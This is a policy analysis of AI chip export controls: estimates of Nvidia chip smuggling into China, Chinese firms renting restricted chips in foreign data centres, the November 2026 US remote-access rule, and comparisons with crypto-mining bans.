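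Nvidia objected to this kind of evidence after an earlier investigation found restricted chips in Chinese tenders. Reuters' *Tech war China acquired US restricted Nvidia AI chips* reported the company's reply that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and were "a negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales. The first point is reasonable for older models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before each was banned. A university that buys four A100s may therefore be getting old stock. That explanation doesn't work for the H100, which Nvidia launched in March 2023, after the controls had begun.

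Procurement records also capture very little of the trade. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, identifies 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Many were buried in large orders for other equipment. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about right, roughly 150,000 chips entered China in a period of that length, so the contracts show fewer than one in 2,000. Customs records show little more, because they can reveal only shipments whose papers name the chips. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million.

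Larger buyers have sometimes published their plans. According to the news site Quartz, Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. That averages about 3,200 chips per site, too few for a 10^26 FLOP training run in a reasonable time unless several sites were used together. The plans don't prove that the companies ever obtained the chips.

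### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, one from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from sales inside China, and combined them. Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the total varies.

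The first model starts from known cases of diversion:

1. Add up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. This comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Reduce the figure for chips that may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate.
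3. Divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%.

Taking the middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three quarters of the Super Micro figure is 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed figure is 55,000, and the other cases add about 30,000. The total is 191,000, or 153,000 after the accuracy discount. Dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

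The second model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a vendor, so it assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade and scales the result up to match. With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 after scaling. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range of vendors and allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban. The model's median for the two years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

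Epoch AI averages the two models, giving the first more weight, and gets a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the compute in China and 3% of the world's.

The blended interval is narrower than either model's own, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Errors partly cancel in an average when they are independent, but these are probably correlated, because both models use the same press investigations and may include some of the same chips. If Epoch AI had instead treated the models as alternatives, either of which might be right, the interval would run from roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

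### Why the detection rate matters so much

The first model's total equals the number of chips seen divided by the share detected, and nobody has measured that share. Suppose, purely as an illustration and not as Epoch AI's result, that investigators have seen 100,000 smuggled chips:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 |
| 80% | 125,000 |

Estimates from the same evidence can differ by a factor of eight, depending on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 80% in its main text, though a note gives the upper end as 60%. It based its central figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25% and 33% of cases respectively. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace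 earlier deals through financial records, as happened with ALX Solutions.

Even 25% may be too low an estimate of the share of smuggled compute that has been detected. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the compute in the list of known cases. If the true total is four times the detected amount, the undetected part equals more than four additional schemes the size of Super Micro's, or a huge number of small ones. Large schemes involve more staff, banks and warehouses, so investigators should find a bigger share of them. But the alleged Super Micro scheme ran for more than two years before charges made it public, so other schemes may be under investigation now.

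The starting figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes that $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers contain about 80,000 chips, but at $400,000 per eight-chip server they would contain 50,000. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, only half of Super Micro's did, and investigators have detected 80% of all smuggling, the first model gives 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each of these assumptions is within Epoch AI's stated ranges, but they are unlikely to all be true, and the busy market in China is evidence against so low a total. Even so, 290,000 looks too high for a lower limit.

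### Other estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used their figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI has set the results side by side, with 90% intervals:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
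| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

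The estimates are closer when counted in chips than in H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and similar models. Each of those counts as about two and a half H100s.

The agreement among these three estimates is weak confirmation because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations and court cases. The estimates also change a lot when new information comes out. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist saw about an even chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, a figure less than a tenth of their later estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents in response to the Super Micro indictment.

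ChinaTalk made one independent check, in which a second analyst estimated China's total compute from what its AI companies would need to train and run their models. The result was almost the same, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But smuggled chips make up only a sixth of ChinaTalk's total, so the two totals would still nearly match if the smuggling estimate were wrong by half. That share is lower than Epoch AI's "third" partly because ChinaTalk's total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

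Better data would be hard to get under current arrangements. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement limit its investigations in China. Researchers have traced smuggled Western parts in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers captured the weapons, but there is no equivalent source of hardware from Chinese data centres.

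In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to keep track of. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted this, telling Congress, "It's happening. It's a fact." Huang has since told the Senate that he believes smuggling takes place. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reported that Nvidia also argues that data centres built from smuggled products are inefficient. ChinaTalk partly agrees, since Nvidia won't repair such chips and it isn't clear how well other engineers can. This is a reason to think that smuggled chips do less work than their number suggests, especially in large clusters, but it doesn't help estimate how many got through.

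### Does legal supply reduce smuggling?

If Chinese companies could buy good chips legally, they would have less reason to pay smugglers. The H20 ban of April 2025 seems to fit this idea, because the US government cut off a large legal supply and a boom in smuggled chips followed.

Epoch AI estimates that legal H20 sales before the ban totaled almost $18 billion, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. Spread over about five quarters, that is $3.6 billion and 44,000 H100-equivalents per quarter. The Financial Times found $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in the three months after the ban, which is also about 44,000 H100-equivalents. So smuggling may have replaced the lost computing speed at less than a third of the cost. It would not have fully replaced the H20, because that chip's fast memory makes it much better at running finished models than its computing speed suggests.

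Still, the H20 ban was not the only cause of the boom. B200s were just becoming available in quantity, and smugglers wanted them whether or not the H20 was on sale. Some were also rushing to act before the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May. When the US lifted the ban in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall, which is consistent with the ban having contributed to the boom. But China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again.

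The January 2026 rule on H200 licences should have been a better test. Under the BIS rule, exporters can apply to sell chips below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth, and their customers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The H200 falls within the limits, but the B200 exceeds them, and blacklisted buyers such as Northwestern Polytechnical remain excluded. Even if many H200s were licensed, smugglers would therefore still have customers among blacklisted buyers and those who want B200s.

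The generous flow of H200s never came, largely because Beijing restricted imports. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

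That stock would be nearly as large as Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled in two years. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $18 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sales to China, or the sources exaggerated. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without explaining why and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported.

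Legal supply probably reduces smuggling by companies that mainly want to run models and can get a licence. There is little evidence for this, because one test overlapped with other changes and the other barely took place. Legal supply also has limited use in compute governance, because a regulator could not supply training chips to the people it wants to keep from training models. It could still shrink the grey market by letting anyone buy chips that are good at running models but poor at training them.

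The main estimates all stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought smuggling might fall in 2026 because several large operations had been broken up, but further arrests and the university purchases show that it has not stopped. Licensed sales will also make smuggling harder to measure, because an H200 in mainland China, almost certainly smuggled before 2026, may now have arrived legally. An investigator would need the chip's serial number and Nvidia's sales records to find out.

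## Renting restricted chips in third countries

Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, training a model over the internet and downloading the result. This was largely lawful until 19 November 2026, when the US began to require licences for the larger arrangements. The new rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers really are and, in some cases, what those customers are computing.

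### Why renting was lawful

A typical arrangement worked like this:

1. A company with no Chinese parent bought Nvidia servers and installed them in, say, Malaysia. It generally needed no US licence.
2. A Chinese company signed a contract to use the servers, often for several years.
3. Its engineers connected over a network, uploaded their code and data, and trained a model.
4. They downloaded the trained model, which is just a file.

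No chip entered China or changed hands, so under BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 the export rules did not apply.

The rules were much stricter about owning chips than renting them. BIS's guidance of mid-2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the same servers, but it did not restrict rentals. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia that it could not buy without a licence.

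The practice began soon after the controls were introduced. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, got access to A100s through cloud services and third parties.

BIS could have acted sooner. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that the bureau could already attach conditions to chip exports bound for foreign data centres. BIS didn't use that power for rentals, probably because officials thought the threat was not yet urgent. It had much less power over data centres inside the United States, since selling chips to a US company within the country is not an export.

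### The known deals

In the largest single contract on record, the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, that is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, which would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks at 40% utilisation.

The rental price works out at $80,000 per chip. An eight-chip server at $400,000 costs $50,000 per chip, and the mark-ups of 28–100% seen on China's grey market would raise that to between $64,000 and $100,000, excluding power, a building and repairs. The comparison is rough because it ignores the length of the contract, but renting seems to have cost about as much as buying smuggled chips, with no risk of arrest. That probably kept some large companies from buying from smugglers, and a few of them may do so under the new rule.

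Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. Much of the region's new capacity is meant for Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. These equal roughly 5,800 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks and 10^26 in about 17 months. Seventeen months is about twice as long as is practical, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has put most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26. Tan reports an argument that deals of this size matter little because training a new frontier model would take orders of magnitude more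 chips, but that looks out of date given these figures.

### Who owns the chips and what the host knows

In these deals, the chips belong to the provider or to a company further up the supply chain. One firm may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may sell the computing time.

There is little public evidence of what host governments knew about the customers. Customs officers could see the chips arrive, accurately labelled, and power companies could see how much electricity was used, but neither record would identify the customer, whose name is in a private contract. Even the provider may not know what the customer is doing. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

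EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that after the US announced its rule, Singapore's ministries said they were consulting companies to assess the effect on business. They had to ask, so even Singapore probably had no complete list of which data centres served Chinese customers.

### The bill in Congress

Congress tried to deal with rentals first. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The revised bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, but it would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote the regulations.

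The Senate version is S. 3519 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It still appears to be waiting for a vote. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the year-end defence package. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) calls the endorsement significant but doesn't name the bills.

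The Act still matters after the November rule because it would also cover data centres inside the United States. The rule licenses exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents from a US provider in the United States. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent there instead.

### What the November rule demands

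BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by declining to ask.

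The limit of about 750 H100s equals a little over 300 B200s. Tencent's contract is about 45 times the limit and INF Tech's is about seven times. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule lets it control large rentals without banning them.

Several other provisions close obvious gaps:

- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence then.
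- **Indirect access.** Computing power that reaches a Chinese company through somebody else counts too.
- **Foreign-made servers.** The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply, as Morrison Foerster explains, so putting the chips in another country's server makes no difference.
- **Ownership checks.** Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate whether anyone in the covered countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

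Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". A separate clause lets some shipments already on their way arrive by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The second main provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Smugglers have routed chips through seemingly legitimate sales to Malaysia or Singapore, and a licensing officer must now review such sales.

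Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption makes sense because Washington can subpoena an American company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But it doesn't cover the first provision, so an American cloud provider in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to ByteDance for training should still need a licence.

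### Hidden owners and resellers

Whether the first provision applies depends entirely on who the customer's true parent company is. Tan points out that customers can hide their owners behind anonymous shell companies and their users' locations behind a virtual private network. Mining pools had the same difficulty locating members who connected through proxies.

Banks already check their customers under "know your customer" rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as a path of least resistance for restricted companies and predicts that the Remote Access Security Act will require similar checks. But these checks rely on documents such as passports and company registers, and in the smuggling cases, people who wrote all the documents could make them consistent. Megaspeed passed Nvidia's review although an apparent shell company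 had taken it over days before.

Resale makes the check harder. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 5,000 chips to a local wholesaler, which sells the time to a firm in Singapore, which sells it to a laboratory in Shanghai. The rule covers the laboratory's indirect access, but the data centre may know only the wholesaler. It could require each reseller to name its customers and let an auditor confirm them. It could also ask where a small firm with no products got the money to rent 5,000 chips. ALX Solutions' bank transfers revealed more than its export papers, and the same would probably be true of resellers.

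Providers bill for computing time, so they do reliably know how much each direct customer uses. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on blacklisted companies and their affiliates, and auditing any renter whose use passes a certain level. This would spare the many small customers whose identity hardly matters, though a patient evader could spread its work over several providers and stay below the level at each. The rule tries to catch training runs split this way by counting linked data centres together, since such runs need fast links between sites, but a company that only wants to run a finished model doesn't need those links.

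Few providers have a strong incentive to look closely at customers who pay on time. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said it would give American companies the legal clarity to report, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill might help a provider that already suspects a customer but worries about the customer's privacy, though it won't do much about providers that prefer not to look for misuse.

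### The exemption for recommendation systems

The data-centre provision does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The agency is probably right about the software, but many of these systems run on the same chips that train language models.

ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains advanced AI models. It could rent a large cluster for TikTok's recommendations without a licence, then use it to train models when demand is low. No one has shown that it does this. To rule it out, someone would have to check what the chips are computing, and the provider would have to monitor workloads that it now says it does not monitor.

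BIS could make the exemption safer by requiring power readings or records of network traffic between the chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas the load from recommending videos rises and falls each day with viewing. An exempt cluster that ran at full capacity every night would deserve an inspection, though this pattern would not prove misuse, because recommender systems need training too.

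### Moving to other countries

When China closed its mines, many miners moved to countries that allowed mining. Renters can't escape the data-centre provision by changing countries, because it applies worldwide. But enforcement will be stronger in some countries than in others. In the five listed countries, an official reviews each sale in advance unless the buyer is American. Japan, where Tencent's provider is based, is not listed, so sales there depend on what the supplier knows or chooses to find out.

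The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, though this will usually happen after chips have started to arrive. Data centres are slower to move than mining machines, because tenants have multi-year contracts and a hall with enough power and cooling for 15,000 B200s is hard to find at short notice. The main risk is therefore that the next data centres will be built in unlisted countries.

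Early figures suggest the rule is having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. If all of that were for B200s at Tencent's price, it would cover about 160,000 chips, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. This is an upper estimate of the effect on Chinese users, because delayed projects may still go ahead with a licence, and some projects may have been for non-Chinese customers and been caught by the five-country requirement.

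SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run the finished models in foreign data centres. To train at home, they would need a lot of good chips in China, whether bought legally, made domestically or smuggled.

### Objections from hosts and critics

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported. The threat is credible because China restricted rare earth exports after the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year.

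Singapore's response was milder. Its ministries said they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, which is not a promise to enforce those laws. Brazil has more reason to be surprised, because the rule doesn't explain why it is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely reason is a data centre that TikTok is developing at the port of Pecém.

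Host countries have to take the rule seriously too, because BIS says it will watch for those that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Critics whose arguments Tan reviews expect such pressure to push Southeast Asian data centres towards Chinese chips, whose suppliers ask fewer questions. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export.

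John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen happen with a BIS rule. The BIS officers who must now judge whether a cluster recommends videos or trains models may therefore have had little say in how the rule distinguishes the two.

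A more practical concern is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may lack the capacity to oversee chip rentals. Tan cites US government auditors who found that BIS was already stretched by checking hardware exports. Most of the work of vetting users will fall on cloud providers, who lose money when a customer fails the check.

### Are rented chips easier to control?

There is a good argument that Washington was better off when Chinese companies rented chips abroad than when they smuggled them into China. Once a smuggled server is in China, the US can only make it difficult to repair. A rented server is at a known address and belongs to a company that probably wants to buy more chips, and the provider can cut off the customer immediately by closing the account. Tan adds that a sudden cut-off would be a powerful response if China's AI became more threatening, but that the US can use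 it only once.

The November rule uses this kind of leverage by threatening operators with "future export restrictions". The threat should work on a provider that plans to grow. It is weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs, or can get more through intermediaries, as Megaspeed apparently did after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

The claim that rented chips are easier to watch is less convincing. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. But Tan thinks Chinese companies preferred data centres in other countries because Washington can see less there. If so, they mostly chose the rentals hardest to watch. There is also no public evidence that anyone used the access that rental provided to find out what Chinese companies were training.

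A cut-off also has to come before the customer downloads the finished model, because closing the account afterwards does not get the model back. The new rule removed the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. At the rate calculated above, Tencent's 15,000 B200s would take about 77 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a training run of that size could finish within the 90-day transition, before the provider needs a licence.

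## What the cases share and where AI training differs

The table lists the foreign rentals alongside the mining bans and the smuggling cases. The estimates in its last column vary greatly in quality. For example, Epoch AI took its Hao Global count from a plea agreement, whereas the Megaspeed figure is only the difference between two sets of records.

| Case | What the rule restricted | Who enforced it | The way round | How it came to light | Best estimate of what escaped |
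|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, mining | All mining | Provinces, on Beijing's orders | Private generators, small sites, foreign proxies | Mining-pool data, machine sales | 12% of the Bitcoin network in 2026 |
| Malaysia, mining | Theft of electricity | Police and the national utility | Bypassed meters | Missing power | About 230 MW on average (known sites only) |
| Kuwait, mining | Mining, which the government treats as illegal | Electricity ministry and police | Cheap household power | Very high household consumption | About 49 MW in one district before the raids |
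| Iran, mining | Unlicensed mining | Grid company, with paid informants | Subsidised connections | Tips, electricity use | 1,400–2,000 MW in 2025 |
| Russia, mining | Mining in listed regions | Utilities and police | Illegal connections, altered meters | Overloaded lines, complaints | Over 400 MW in Irkutsk region in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (alleged) | Chip exports to China | US agencies | Front company | Not public | 400 A100s |
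| Hao Global (guilty plea) | Chip exports to China | US agencies | False end users | Seizure at export, then a tip | 1,776 chips |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | Chip exports to China | US agencies | False labels, freight forwarders | Customs check, then business records | About 1,600 H100s |
| Super Micro servers (alleged, one guilty plea) | Chip exports to China | US agencies | Pass-through buyer, dummy servers | Not fully public | About 10,000 chips in three weeks, perhaps 50,000 in all |
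| Megaspeed (no charges) | Chip exports to China | US agencies | Suspected diversion by a real data-centre company | US monitoring, then journalists | 0–50,000 chips |
| All chip smuggling, 2024–25 | Chip exports to China | US agencies | All of the above | Court files, press reports | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Foreign rentals (largely lawful until November 2026) | Buying chips, but not renting them | No one | Data centres in third countries | Press reports | At least 17,300 Blackwell chips in two deals |

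### The price gap

People evaded more when obeying the rule was expensive. Licensed miners in Iran paid far more for electricity than illegal ones, and about 85% of mining there was unlicensed. The miners arrested in Johor would have spent most of their income on electricity if they had paid for it.

For chip smugglers, the price gap determines how many shipments the authorities have to seize before the trade loses money. Suppose a smuggler resells chips at a mark-up *m* and loses a share *q* of shipments. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler breaks even when

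(1 − *q*) × (1 + *m*) = 1, or *q* = *m* / (1 + *m*).

At the 28% mark-up on one broker's large order, smuggling becomes unprofitable once agents seize 22% of shipments. If smugglers sell for double what they paid, agents have to seize half. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that caught Hao Global, seized more than $50 million in goods. The scheme involved at least $160 million worth of exports and attempted exports, so agents seized roughly 31%. Even against this unusually successful investigation, someone selling at double the price could have made a profit before the arrests.

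The price-gap argument does not explain the 2024 chip trade well. Smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, yet smugglers moved an estimated 140,000 of them. Most likely they expected to lose so few shipments that a thin margin was enough. By the same formula, a 10% mark-up covers losses of only 9%. The grey-market price could therefore be an easy way to track how well enforcement is working. If demand and supply are steady, a rising mark-up suggests that smuggling is getting harder.

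China in the summer of 2021 was the opposite exception. As mines closed, the rewards for anyone still mining roughly doubled, but Chinese mining collapsed anyway. A wide price gap makes more people try to evade a rule, but a determined government can still stop most of them for a while.

### The step with the fewest questions

Evasion can happen in closely policed countries as well as in less-watched ones. Miners left China for Kazakhstan, and smugglers sent chips through Malaysia and Singapore. But Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought chips from the computer maker Lenovo in North Carolina and at first said they were for an American user, The Wire China reports. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, pointed out that law enforcement is much more active in the United States than along the usual Asian routes.

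Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Buying within the United States was presumably attractive because a domestic sale is not an export, so no licensing officer reviews it. Evaders seem to look for the step in the supply chain with the least scrutiny, which can be in a well-policed country.

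They also change routes quickly. After BIS agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, he turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Investigators say chips left those warehouses for Canada.

Most of the smuggling cases involved ordinary businesses. Fanyue Gong, who is accused of organising the relabelling, ran a company that provided IT services to supermarkets and karaoke bars. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists who may already have a legitimate trading company.

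The Super Micro allegations describe more than opportunism. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that the company's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Prosecutors say two of the defendants worked to lift the holds, and that one of them arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space. An outside trader could hardly have done all of this. If sellers had to report every hold to the regulator, an executive would find it harder to lift one quietly.

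### Who noticed

Utilities found many of the illegal mines by looking for missing power or unusual loads. In the chip cases, investigators relied more on documents and informants, and journalists uncovered much of what the public knows about the grey market.

The Department of Commerce probably noticed Megaspeed before journalists did, although the company became famous through the press. According to Commerce and the Department of Justice, Commerce had flagged the company through its own monitoring at least a year before Bloomberg published its investigation.

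Payment records look underused. Most of ALX's known funding came from Hong Kong and China, and prosecutors in the Houston case allege that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Yet only two of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence, while five include whistleblower protection. Informants may need incentives as well as protection. Grunewald said the person who reported the Gatekeeper shipments did so "out of the goodness of their heart", and he supports a bill in Congress that would strengthen the incentive to report.

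### Whose territory the hardware is in

Governments enforce mining bans where the machines run. They have police, courts and electricity meters there, though a province that profits from mining may be slow to use them. The US enforces its export controls mainly where companies sell the chips. Once the chips reach China, American agents can't seize them, and the Chinese authorities have no duty to help.

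Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler has a reason to mislabel servers when they leave Malaysia, but the buyer can declare them honestly in China because importing them isn't a crime there. At $50,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 64,000 chips. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as goods that passed through a third country. Still, the Chinese government may hold some of the best records of smuggling, and it has little reason to share them.

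An AI agreement could resemble either the mining bans or the export controls on chips. If China and the United States both signed and meant to comply, each would look for violators at home, and the mining results from Malaysia and Kuwait would be relevant. If one of them stayed out, the other would return to controlling exports. If one signed and then cheated, its own police and power companies would help hide the hardware, and none of the mining cases involved that kind of help on a national scale.

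### Why training is harder to hide than mining

Mining can be divided among machines that work independently. Each machine's chance of success depends on its own guesses, so 10,000 machines spread across 1,000 shops earn about as much as 10,000 in one hall, and each shop needs only an ordinary internet connection.

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each site has to send a two-byte update for every parameter after each step. Sending those 2 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 4.4 hours, so 10,000 steps would take five years. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster. Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often, but large runs still work best on closely linked chips.

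Totals for smuggled chips can be misleading, because 660,000 H100-equivalents scattered among universities and companies can't easily train one model, whereas mining machines add to the total hash rate wherever they are. Heim doubts that schemes like Hao Global's could supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that he thinks frontier development needs. He is probably right about Hao Global, which sought 7,000 chips and got only about a quarter of them into China. But the alleged Super Micro shipments were much larger, and probably enough for a 10^26 FLOP run.

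Training also needs more upkeep than mining, because one failed chip can interrupt a whole training run, whereas a broken mining machine loses its owner only that machine's income. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hands-on maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a 100,000 H100-equivalent training run under the sea. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain, but they would still need visits from technicians and deliveries of spare parts.

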